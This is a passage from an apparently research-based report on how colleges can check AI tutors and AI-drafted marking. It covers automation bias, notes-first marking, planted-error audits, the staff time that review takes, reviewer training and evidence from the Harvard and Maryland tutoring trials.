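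### Rare errors are harder to catch

In most of these experiments, errors were common. Three in ten of the later suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong, as was every mark shown to the Greek teachers. A reviewer of a good AI tutor might read 50 or 100 replies before reaching a mistake, and people are worse at spotting things that rarely appear.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect. One cause is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so faster and faster. Reviewers who accept one sound draft after another could easily develop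 the same habit.

Reading feedback differs from searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent because errors are rarer. If she reads all 10,000 replies, 80 errors reach students with either model. If she reads only 30 per cent of them, 164 errors reach students with the old model and 94 with the new one. The new model helps more in the second case because she was catching few of the errors to begin with.

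The college would see the acceptance rate rise after such a change. It would probably attribute the rise, correctly, to the better model and not notice that the review had become less effective.

Reviewers can do well when errors are frequent and they know what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Clinicians reviewing notes of their own consultations can remember what the patient said. A marker who has already worked through the student's script has a similar advantage over one who starts with the model's comments. Omissions may be especially hard to spot, even in medical notes, because nothing on the page points to them. The shortened readings at Fort Leavenworth pose the same difficulty.

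### Notes before the draft

One remedy is to have markers form their own view before they see the AI's. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes this method in a year-long pilot of AI marking that began in 2025. Jisc provides digital services to colleges and universities in Britain. Participants in the pilot tried specialist marking tools and general chatbots. One of Jisc's few rules was that a person had to keep oversight.

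Early in the pilot, Jisc identified two problems. Educators might let the AI's feedback influence them without meaning to, especially when it looked like a complete evaluation. They might also click "next" after only a glance at the work and the feedback. Besides laziness, Jisc points to the pilot's purpose, which was to reduce workload. A marker who checks everything thoroughly may reasonably ask why she is using AI at all.

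In what Jisc calls "dual marking", the educator reads the student's work and makes notes before opening the AI's feedback. She then compares her notes with the feedback and gives the software her notes on both the work and the feedback, which it uses to write a second draft. For the car script, she might write "good method, should be sine, four marks". If the AI's draft praises the equation or proposes zero marks, she can easily see the conflict.

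Jisc suggests that educators save time by limiting their notes to overall effectiveness and a few standout points, while the AI assesses the criteria and writes the detailed comments. This weakens the check, because notes can expose only the errors they touch on. A note such as "clear layout, good diagram" does not conflict with a draft that marks the cosine as correct. Markers should therefore record a verdict on each criterion where a mistake by the AI would change the grade. They also have to read the second draft, because the model may introduce new errors while rewriting.

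Jisc calls the approach successful but gives no figures on errors caught, with or without notes. Before the pilot, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggested holding back the AI's decision until the end to limit automation bias and anchoring. The teaching assistants in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* worked in this order, but that trial compared marking with and without drafts. To learn whether the order matters, a college would have to show some markers the draft first and others the script first, with the same known errors in both groups.

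### Reusing a marker's own comments

Graide, one of the specialist tools in Jisc's pilot, recommends only comments the educator has already written. According to Jisc, it looks for patterns that link those comments to features of students' work, and it does not use a large language model. When similar work appears, Graide recommends the matching comments, and the educator checks that each one reflects her earlier judgement.

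If the software only reuses the marker's own comments, it cannot add a made-up journal article or coefficient of friction, and she should be able to recognise a comment that does not belong. But it can still attach a correct comment to the wrong script. Suppose the marker has told ten students, "This should be sine, not cosine." An eleventh student measures the angle from the vertical and correctly writes cos 70°, which equals sin 20°. The comment would be wrong for this student, but the marker might approve it because she remembers writing it. The software could also repeat any mistake in her original comments across the class.

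Jisc doesn't report how often Graide's recommendations are wrong or how often the educators who check them catch the errors. Graide's design probably prevents some of the false statements that language models produce, but it is unknown whether educators catch more of the remaining errors.

### Planting errors on purpose

A college can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing drafts with known errors into their normal work. If an AI tutor's replies need approval, the software would stop any planted draft that a reviewer accepted from reaching a student. For grading, adding invented scripts would be safer than inserting errors into a real student's feedback. The college should tell staff that it will run tests, but not when.

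The planted errors should resemble the model's real errors, including conceptual errors, omissions and correct answers marked wrong. Some invented scripts should come with sound feedback, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent. If 10,000 replies contained 200 errors and reviewers read every reply, between about 55 and 108 errors would still reach students. That is precise enough to show that reviewers miss some errors, but not to compare two teaching assistants who each saw five planted errors. Planting many more would improve the estimate, but errors would then be more common than in practice, and reviewers might catch a larger share of them than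 in an ordinary week.

Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, but the evidence for this is mixed and comes from visual search. In the experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images did not raise the share of targets detected above that of double screening, a demanding comparison because double screening uses two readers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to improve searches for rare targets with several methods, including forcing people to slow down and having them work in pairs. The only method that increased detection was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

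For a marking team, such a burst might be ten prepared scripts at the start of a session, half of them with faulty AI comments, followed immediately by the answers. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with university markers. The extra false alarms would matter less than in a hospital, where one can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, because a marker who wrongly suspects an AI comment loses only a few minutes checking a correct derivation.

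## The time, staff and skills that checking takes

A marker who checks an AI draft carefully may spend longer on it than she would have spent writing her own comments. Whether she saves time depends on how long she takes to read a draft (*r*), what share of drafts need editing (*p*), how long an edit takes (*t*) and how long the whole job takes without AI (*w*). On average, a draft saves time only if

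*r* + *p* × *t* < *w*

In an invented example, a marker takes 6 minutes to read a draft of the comments on an essay. Half of the drafts need editing, which takes another 6 minutes, so she spends an average of 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9 minutes on each. Reading the essay and commenting on it unaided would take her 15 minutes, so the draft appears to save her an average of 6 minutes.

But this marker hasn't read the essay independently. If she first spends 8 minutes reading it and making notes, as in notes-first marking, her total rises to 17 minutes, which is 2 minutes longer than working without the draft. The 15 minutes of unaided work include 8 minutes of reading and 7 of writing, and the draft can replace only the writing. The 9-minute version is faster only because she skips the reading that would have shown her whether the comments were right.

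A thorough marker can still save time if the drafts are short. If she reads each one in 3 minutes instead of 6, her total is 14 minutes per essay, a saving of one minute.

The condition leaves out drafts that the marker discards. She reads those and then does the job herself, so the left side needs another term, the share discarded times *w*. At EPFL, the instructor edited or added a comment to 29 per cent of the forum replies and deleted 44.7 per cent. With those shares and the times above, a marker who had to replace every deleted draft would average about 14.4 minutes and lose nearly all of the 6-minute saving, even without an independent first reading.

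Setting up the software also takes time. A lecturer who spends 20 hours writing instructions, clarifying the marking criteria and testing the output would recover that time after 200 essays if the software saves her 6 minutes per essay, or after 1,200 if it saves one minute.

The condition also assumes that the marker would have written the comment anyway. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* studied a machine learning course where comments were optional, and assistants working without drafts left no comment on 78 per cent of answers. For those answers *w* is close to zero, so reading a draft can only add time. This probably explains part of the 10.55 extra seconds per answer. When assistants did write a comment, the time they took did not differ significantly with and without drafts.

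The measured times give colleges little reason to expect AI-drafted feedback to save time, and the Michigan trial also found no reduction. The main contrary claim is that marking rose by 57 per cent with GARF, but there was no record of the hours worked. A department can settle the question for its own courses by timing the marking of about 30 scripts with AI drafts and about 30 without, as long as markers read the student's work in both cases.

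### What instructors report about their workload

Survey results are more favourable, though they cover more than checking. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) collected 18,114 responses from faculty in 35 countries. Among those who used AI in their teaching and answered the question, 63 per cent agreed that it reduced the time they spent on routine teaching tasks and 15 per cent disagreed. In the United States and Canada, 40 per cent agreed and 33 per cent disagreed.

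Instructors' answers are much less favourable when the question covers their whole workload. Time for Class, an annual survey published by the learning technology company D2L and the consultancy Tyton Partners, had more than 3,000 respondents in 2025, according to eCampus News' *Faculty Workload can Drop with Daily AI Use* (2025). In that year's results, summarised in D2L's *The AI Paradox*, 38 per cent of instructors said generative AI had increased their workload and only 11 per cent said it had reduced it.

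The two results are compatible because a lecturer might save an hour on slides but spend two extra hours redesigning an assignment that students can now complete with a chatbot. Of the instructors with more work, 71 per cent cited concerns about cheating, 61 per cent the redesign of assessments and 47 per cent the time spent learning AI tools, according to D2L. None of these involves checking an AI tutor's replies, so the 38 per cent figure is not evidence that oversight takes a lot of work.

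Daily users were more positive, with 36 per cent reporting less work in 2025 and 26 per cent reporting more. D2L's *AI Is Here. The Question Now Is What You Do With It* reports that in 2026 daily users were nearly four times as likely as monthly users to report a reduction, and concludes that colleges should move faculty towards daily use. This does not follow, because people who find that a tool saves them time are more likely to use it every day. A lecturer whose subject the model handles badly would not save time by using it more often. D2L also sells software to colleges, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

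Instructors who say AI saves them time probably save most of it when preparing material. The University of British Columbia (UBC) surveyed 491 of its faculty in February and March 2026. Of the 288 who used AI for teaching, 59 per cent used it to create course materials, 18 per cent to draft feedback and 7 per cent to grade. One said that it made creating new materials "MUCH faster". Some of those who avoided AI said that fact-checking and editing its output took longer than starting from scratch. Both may be right about their own work, because a lecturer can judge a set of discussion questions quickly but has to verify every claim in a page of technical notes.

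### A term of live tutoring

If 300 students each send an AI tutor 20 questions a week for 12 weeks, the tutor writes 72,000 replies. A person who spends 30 seconds on each reply needs 600 hours to read them all. This example is hypothetical, and real use can be heavier. In the cybersecurity course with 309 students, the average student sent about 461 queries in a semester, compared with 240 in the example.

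The total depends heavily on what staff do with each reply.

| Time per reply | Hours in the term | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| 11 seconds | 220 | 18 |
| 30 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 2 minutes | 2,400 | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 6,000 | 500 |

Eedi's estimate implies that tutors took roughly eleven seconds to approve each short mathematics message. Two minutes might be enough to read the student's working and the earlier turns, and five would allow some rewriting. According to D2L, educators spend 26 hours a week on teaching and learning, so even at 30 seconds a reply, the reading would take up nearly two people's entire teaching time.

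Checking a sample takes far less time than checking every reply. The lecturer could put 300 trial questions to the tutor before term and audit two random samples of 300 replies during it. Checking these 900 replies at 2 minutes each would take 30 hours. Another hour a week for students' reports would bring the total to 42 hours, about one full working week. A change of model halfway through would add 20 hours for a new test and a new sample.

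A course of 30 students needs almost the same number of hours, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on how many replies the tutor has written. Small courses therefore need many more hours per student for the same assurance. Courses that use the same tutor could share the work of testing its general behaviour, but each would still need someone to check that the replies fit what its own students have learned.

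### Who does the checking, and who pays for it

The people who check AI output differ widely in what they know and what their time costs. They include professors, qualified teachers, instructional designers, outside experts and students. In the machine learning course, the 11 markers were seven graduate students and four undergraduates.

Researchers sometimes pay for work that a department might expect for free. Before their trial, Lu and colleagues recruited five experienced teaching assistants for 20 one-hour Zoom sessions. In the sessions, the assistants compared the model's comments on essays with those they had already written in the usual way. They received a $25 gift card per session. At that rate, the 600 hours of reading in the example above would cost $15,000, and a professor's time would cost considerably more.

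Departments can easily overlook this work. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* draws on research into "invisible work", which an organisation depends on but doesn't measure or formally recognise. Checking drafts fits this description. If the department counts only scripts completed, a marker who accepts every draft unread looks more productive than one who works through the physics.

A college should therefore put checking into workload plans and assistants' contracts as a number of hours. It can also use that number to test whether the plan is realistic. If a course leader assigns 20 hours of an assistant's time to 1,000 drafts, each draft gets 72 seconds, which is only enough for a glance. The college can see this before term and add hours, shorten the drafts or have the assistant check fewer of them.

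Colleges usually hire outside experts for a fixed task, such as approving a set of exam questions. If a manual or the model changes six months later, the material needs a second review, but the expert's contract may have ended. The budget for material that depends on current doctrine should include that second review.

### The skills a reviewer needs

Checking a reply about the car problem takes four kinds of knowledge. One is subject knowledge, because the reviewer must know that the component along the slope needs the sine. Another is teaching judgement, which she needs to decide whether to tell the student so, ask which side of the triangle lies along the slope, or let the student find the mistake.

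A reviewer who knows how models fail knows where to look. A model may agree with a confident student, cite a source that does not exist or answer from last year's problem sheet, all in fluent prose. Finally, the reviewer must know how to use the tool. She should be able to tell whether the model received the student's photo and which documents the search returned, and she should know how to stop a reply or report a fault.

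Being strong in one skill does not make up for being weak in another. A professor of mechanics can spot the cosine but may assume that the model has read a photo it never received. An enthusiastic AI user may write excellent instructions but still approve the wrong equation. For worksheets and exams, a college can divide the skills between a designer and a subject-matter expert. Live approval is harder to staff because one person needs all four skills and must use them while a student waits.

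Subject knowledge only partly protects against automation bias, as the radiologists' results showed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also examines the bias in accidents involving Tesla's autopilot, airliners and air defence systems. Working in pairs may help less than one would hope. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an experiment in which flight crews who received wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with only a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. Two markers who see the same AI comment could likewise talk less than they would without one.

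Many faculty do not say they have the skills that checking requires. In the Digital Education Council survey, 47 per cent chose the statement that they understand AI content may be wrong and recognise that verifying it is important. Another 36 per cent said they systematically evaluate output for accuracy, bias and the reliability of its sources, and 12 per cent said they can audit a model's reasoning and compare models. The remaining 5 per cent reported little or no understanding.

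These are self-ratings, which can be very inaccurate. In UBC's *Faculty Perceptions of Generative AI*, 60 per cent of faculty considered their own AI knowledge sufficient for teaching, but only 14 per cent considered their students' knowledge sufficient for learning. Among students, 61 per cent considered their own knowledge sufficient and 40 per cent thought their teachers' was. Because each group rated its own knowledge more highly than the other's, testing whether people catch planted errors would be a better guide to who can review.

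### Cadets and the public at West Point

If training made people better at rejecting wrong AI advice, colleges could train reviewers before giving them real drafts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct military evidence so far. It compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

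Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

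The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for other differences.

Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when they read that it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. This suggests an easy step for colleges, which is to tell reviewers the error rate from the last audit.

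The paper also reports that both groups were equally likely to reject correct AI advice, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. This comparison may mean little, because the cadets' figure probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The figure covers 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 520 easier trials in which cadets would have received AI advice of any kind. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept her answer when the AI confirmed it would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the software.

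The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the groups differed in many other ways, most importantly in skill at the task. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

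The public sample also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets answered in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not matter much because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. West Point also selects its students, and more of the cadets were men and studied science or engineering. The cadets volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit, which might have made them more careful.

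After adjustment, people's knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict how often they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education made the difference. Cadets may have done better because of military training, ability or motivation. Kahn and colleagues think training is a likely cause, but write that they cannot definitively prove it and that the mechanism is beyond the paper's scope.

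The Defense One article *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* presents the result as an effect of training, although the study did not compare trained with untrained cadets. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Other soldiers may trust AI too little. A study of Israeli military personnel, discussed in *AI for Military Support* on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier, 2026), found aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. A college therefore cannot assume that officers all trust AI too much or all trust it too little.

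A staff college or university could easily run a fairer test of training. It would randomly assign half of its new markers to train in September and the other half in January. In December, both groups would review the same drafts, some with known errors. Any clear difference between the groups would be due to the training, and the test would use the task the markers actually do.

### What faculty training exists

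Short courses on AI could do harm if they raise confidence faster than skill. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined how knowledge of AI relates to trust in it, using a survey of 9,000 adults from which the West Point comparison group also came. Their later paper compares this relationship to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners become overconfident after learning a little. By that account, someone who has just taken an introductory workshop might be more easily misled than an experienced user.

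The Uniformed Services University in Maryland, which trains doctors and other health professionals for the American armed forces, has run a faculty development programme on AI in health education. It is not known whether the programme improves checking. *Transforming Military Healthcare Education and Training* (2025), a literature review, includes quotes and images from a study of the programme but notes that the study is not complete. It argues that educators must be willing to learn to use AI safely, effectively and ethically. That is reasonable, but a college cannot tell from it how many hours educators need or what they will be able to do afterwards.

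*Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (Yandura, 2025) describes a three-day module that the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies at Fort Leavenworth first taught in July 2025. The module had ten and a half hours of class time and covered AI theory, ethics, the use of tools such as CamoGPT and the leadership of organisations that use AI. Six students from the previous class developed it under two faculty mentors, and the faculty adopted their final draft almost unchanged.

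The evidence that the module worked comes from participants' comments. One major, initially unsure about AI, said that after the second day he could use tools he had never heard of before. His comment suggests that he learned to use the tools, but it does not show that he could spot a false answer. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a course that makes sceptics enthusiastic about AI might make them worse reviewers. The school could test this by giving students ten AI-written answers about doctrine before and after the module and counting the errors they find.

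Some instructors teach themselves to use AI tools. In Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2025), Kelly Ihme and Matt Rasmussen of the Army War College describe three years of trying different tools, comparing the results and following experts. They now train colleagues, and they want faculty and students to learn to evaluate AI content critically as well as write prompts. They also say that AI significantly reduces the work of giving feedback, but they give no measurements. Their three years of practice may well have taught them how models fail, but a new instructor with a term's teaching to prepare does not have that long to learn.

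Civilian colleges offer training too, but many faculty find it inadequate. In the Digital Education Council's survey, 64 per cent of faculty said they had taken part in AI literacy training, but only 6 per cent fully agreed that their institution had provided sufficient resources for it (*Who Gets Left Behind When Institutions Move Too Fast on AI?*, 2026). The article praises UBC for short teaching courses that it can update quickly, but only 19 per cent of UBC faculty agreed that the university provides sufficient training and support, while 44 per cent disagreed. In a survey of American faculty by Elon University and AAC&U (2026), an association of colleges, 70 per cent named the lack of training and support as an obstacle to wider use of AI, Columbia Gorge News reports.

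The research sessions that Lu and colleagues held could also serve as training, if each new marker went through five essays this way with an experienced colleague. If a session took two hours, training ten markers would take 40 staff hours, including the colleagues' time.

### Whether junior staff will learn enough to check

Today's experienced reviewers learned their job without AI drafts. A lecturer who has marked hundreds of mechanics scripts recognises a cosine error at once and knows which students make it because they misread the diagram. She learned this by working out what had gone wrong in each script. A teaching assistant who starts with the AI's diagnosis can skip that step, so he may not learn to catch the model's errors, which the college may need him to do in ten years.

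Nobody appears to have followed teaching assistants for long enough to measure this loss. The nearest evidence comes from the Digital Education Council's survey of students. Among those who used AI for learning, about a fifth said they found problems harder to work through without it, and 19 per cent said they retained less because they relied on it. These figures are self-reported, and 61 per cent also said that AI freed them to think more about ideas. They are still relevant to marking, because many teaching assistants were taking the same courses a year or two earlier.

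There are reasons to expect less harm. The assistants in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* used the drafts less as the semester went on, which is evidence against growing dependence, although by then they were writing fewer comments altogether. Beginners might also learn a good deal from clear explanations of errors that would have taken them an hour to describe.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether assistants mark before or after they see a draft. Assistants who mark first, as those in that course did, keep practising diagnosis, while those who see the draft first get the same explanations but less practice.

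A college can also reserve some scripts for marking without AI. Suppose five assistants share 1,000 scripts and AI drafts save 6 minutes per script. Marking a fifth of the scripts without drafts would take 20 more hours, or four per assistant. Each assistant would diagnose 40 scripts alone, and an experienced colleague could look over a few of them. The department would also learn how long its markers take unaided, which is the value of *w* it needs to work out whether the drafts save time.

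## What oversight costs in personalisation and reach

A college would like its AI tutor's replies to be tailored to each student's work, immediate, and checked by a person before the student reads them, but it can have only two of the three. Staff can check a hint such as "Draw the forces and mark the angle" before term, and the software can then send it immediately, even at midnight, but every student stuck on that problem gets the same words. A reply about the cosine in one student's third line cannot be written until she sends that line, so she must either wait for someone to check it or receive it unchecked.

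Larger classes make the choice harder. A worksheet needs one review whether 30 students use it or 3,000, but the number of individual replies grows with the class. Ten times as many students as in the earlier example would produce 720,000 replies in a term. If staff numbers stay fixed, a college checks a smaller share of replies as it adds students.

Live replies may be less personal than they seem. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of AI tutoring and found only 20 systems that explicitly estimated what the student knew, 14 of which used the estimate to decide what to do next. The rest mostly respond to what the student has just typed, and a student who doesn't know what she has misunderstood may not ask about it.

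A tutor can also personalise by choosing among prepared exercises. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes an experiment with close to 800 Taiwanese school pupils learning Python. All had the same AI tutor, but half got the problems in a fixed order, while software chose each next problem for the others based on how they were doing. The second group did better on the final exam. A college could have staff check every problem in such a collection before term and still give each student a different sequence, which would leave only the conversation about the problems unchecked.

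### The case for reach, and the results

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* that many college students have no help outside scheduled hours. Four of the five authors list an affiliation with HiTA AI, a company, so they may have an interest in the solution, but the problem is real. A lecturer with 400 students cannot talk through each one's homework. A distance learner with a full-time job studies after the teaching assistants have gone home, and an officer on deployment may have a free hour when it is three in the morning on campus. If a person must approve each AI reply before it is sent, these students wait the longest, because their hours overlap least with the reviewers' hours.

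There is little evidence that AI tutors benefit the students they are meant to reach. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a tutor with retrieval-augmented generation in an introductory marketing course and found no significant effect on performance, interest or confidence. Face-to-face students and those without jobs used it more, the opposite of what the argument for reach implies. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* presents pharmacy tutors as round-the-clock help for large classes. Students who used one of these tutors scored higher than non-users, but the difference was not statistically significant, and keen students may have used it more. No published trial appears to have tested an AI tutor with deployed service members.

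In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to one of three groups. One had only a textbook, one had an AI tutor available throughout, and one had the same tutor only after a period of reading by themselves. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

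That last comparison weakens the case that waiting for approval helps students by making them think. The compulsory reading period did not help here, though it differs from waiting for a single reply. In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, the gains went mainly to students who knew less at the start and to those less prone to procrastination and distraction, according to a summary by 190researchblog.

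Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a review by Stanford's AI Hub for Education, which found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its database tested the effect of a particular use of generative AI in schools or universities. Students who used it for explanations or practice generally learned more than those who used it to complete their work, but neither use had consistently positive results.

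### The Harvard physics trial

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran a trial in autumn 2023 with 194 students in a Harvard physics course for life sciences majors, and published the results in 2025. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and one in an active-learning class, where students work through the material together under an instructor. Half took the AI lesson in the first week and half in the second, so the result does not depend on one group being stronger.

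Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports preliminary average test scores of 4.4 after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. The published medians were 4.5 and 3.5, according to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news article. Students typically spent 49 minutes on the AI lesson and about 60 in class.

The widely repeated claim that students learned twice as much from the AI lesson refers to their gain over a test they took before the lesson. Median final scores were 4.5 for the AI lesson and 3.5 for the class. The AI lesson's gain can be more than double only if the starting score was above 2.5, which means the class gained less than a point. The AI lesson still did better than good teaching, but the difference in final scores was one point.

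Staff did most of their checking before the lessons. Kestin's team wrote instructions for each lesson and put refined, "content-rich" prompts into the software. The team could vet only the instructions and content in advance, because the replies depended on what students typed, although the Harvard Gazette describes the conversations as "pre-vetted".

Worked solutions are particularly useful content of this kind. If the prompt for the car problem contains a checked derivation ending in 11.6 metres per second, the model can compare the student's equation with it instead of solving the problem itself. One expert's work then supports thousands of individual replies. The model can still misread the student's equation, and a mistake in the solution would affect the whole class, as it could in LLteacher.

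The trial had no group that used the same model without the team's preparation, so it cannot show how much the preparation contributed. It also covered only two lessons, too few to show an effect on a semester's grades. Kestin does not recommend giving students an ordinary chatbot without guidance. In Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn, not just do assignments* (2025), he says that students who get ChatGPT that way often do worse on the test because they rely on it instead of thinking for themselves.

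### The Maryland trial

In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland tested its own AI tutor before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, which is the study of falling grades that Barshay reported. The researchers followed 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in many subjects, and randomly assigned half of the instructors to add the tutor to their courses.

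Playtech reports that, in a comparison of 1,353 students across sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by an average of 4.12 points out of 100. This is 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The estimated loss was greater for first-generation students, whose parents typically did not complete a degree. Participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. In the full sample, the average fall in grades was 2.88 points and not statistically significant, but the fall in participation was similarly large.

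Wrong replies from the tutor cannot explain much of this, because only 14.63 per cent of the students with access ever used it. If those students had accounted for the whole 4.12-point fall, they would have lost an average of about 28 points, which is hard to believe. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* confirms that the findings held even for students who had access but never used the tool.

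In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), Jennifer King Rice, the provost and senior author, suggests that offering the tutor may have signalled to students that AI was acceptable in general and led them to other chatbots. Access to the tutor may also have reduced visits to office hours and time with other students. When the university recruited instructors, it listed fewer repetitive questions in office hours among the benefits (University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study*), but such a question can be how a struggling student starts a conversation with her lecturer.

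The size of the effect is uncertain. Students in a section share an instructor, so one strict marker can lower many grades at once, and with only 30 instructors such differences may not average out. The instructors also knew whether their section had the tutor. Even so, the trial does not support the idea that access alone helps.

Instructors controlled the course material that the tutor drew on, including lecture recordings. In an update, the University of Maryland (2025) reminded them to replace outdated syllabi copied from the previous semester. This control didn't let them see what the tutor told students. Rice says the university had made the tools available without clear guidance for faculty or students. She now suggests giving instructors regular reports on how students use the tutor.

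### Why the two trials may differ

The Harvard students had to work through a prepared lesson with the tutor, while using the tutor was optional at Maryland and most students ignored it. Playtech reports that 73.8 per cent of the 3,460 requests Maryland students sent were for direct answers, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 per cent were for feedback on their own work. The Harvard team had designed its lessons around having students solve problems step by step.

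The trials also measured different outcomes. The Harvard trial tested what students knew after one lesson, while the Maryland trial looked at their grades after a semester of lectures, homework and exams. Both results could hold at the same university. A prepared AI lesson might teach the week's physics well, while an optional tutor offered alongside it might lead students to open their course materials less often.

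Guidance may be part of the explanation, but it does not guarantee better grades. CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes two economics classes in Massachusetts. Students in one class could use AI with structured guidance and had to disclose their use. They participated more and were more satisfied than students in the class without AI, but their grades were no better.

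Closer checking of replies would probably have changed little at Maryland. One person spending a minute on each could have read the replies to all 3,460 requests in about 58 hours. That might have protected some users from errors, but it could not have helped the 85 per cent who never asked the tutor anything.

### What the Stanford brief means by oversight

The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a Stanford brief mainly about schools, concludes that human oversight improves pupils' engagement with AI tutors but does not by itself get them to practise enough to learn more. Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026) shortens this to say that oversight "helps engagement, but not achievement". This wording could mislead a college, because the people providing oversight in the main trials behind it did not check what the AI wrote.

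*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports those trials, in which 355 American primary school pupils used an AI reading tutor. Some worked alone, while others had a person beside them who checked in with the group, encouraged pupils to continue and fixed technical problems. In one district these helpers were middle school pupils. The human support raised use of the software by about one minute a week in one district and 4.4 minutes in the other. Pupils with support read 71 and 80 per cent more stories, but their reading scores did not improve.

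The software's provider recommends 30 minutes of use a week. Pupils working alone averaged two to five minutes a week, and helpers added roughly 22 minutes in one district and 98 in the other over the whole study, so it is unsurprising that scores stayed flat. The trials provide little evidence about whether catching wrong replies improves learning. They do show, as Maryland did, that a college can worry about the quality of replies that few students will read.

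University evidence on human guidance is also weak. *Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* reports that, at a Sri Lankan medical school, students whose tutor guided their use of AI improved slightly more than a comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The forms of oversight compared

| Form of oversight | Outputs a person sees | Delay for the student | Staff time | Room for personalisation |
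|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | All, before use | None when the student needs the material | Once per item, whatever the class size | Low in the text, higher if software chooses the item |
| Approval before sending | All, before sending | Seconds if staff are on duty, otherwise hours | Grows with every question | High |
| Direct tutoring with monitoring | A sample, afterwards | None | Nearly fixed for each course | High, within the tutor's instructions |
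| AI-drafted feedback and grades, decided by an examiner | All, if the examiner reads them | Days, as with ordinary marking | Grows with every script | High, but only after the work is handed in |

In the earlier example of 300 students, the monitoring sample was 600 of 72,000 replies, or less than 1 per cent. With approval, a person sees every reply, as the Eedi tutors saw every LearnLM draft, but may still miss problems in it.

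The Harvard and Maryland tutors both belong in the third row because they answered students directly. Their opposite results suggest that the form of oversight affects learning less than what staff prepare and what they ask students to do with the tutor. Most practical arrangements combine forms of oversight from more than one row.

### Stricter checks for higher stakes

A college can let the AI tutor answer some questions directly and hold others for approval. The National Student Support Accelerator calls for human review of personalised practice materials before pupils use them, but does not rank the materials by risk. A workable ranking would consider how much harm a wrong reply could do, whether anyone could undo that harm, and whether the student could spot the error.

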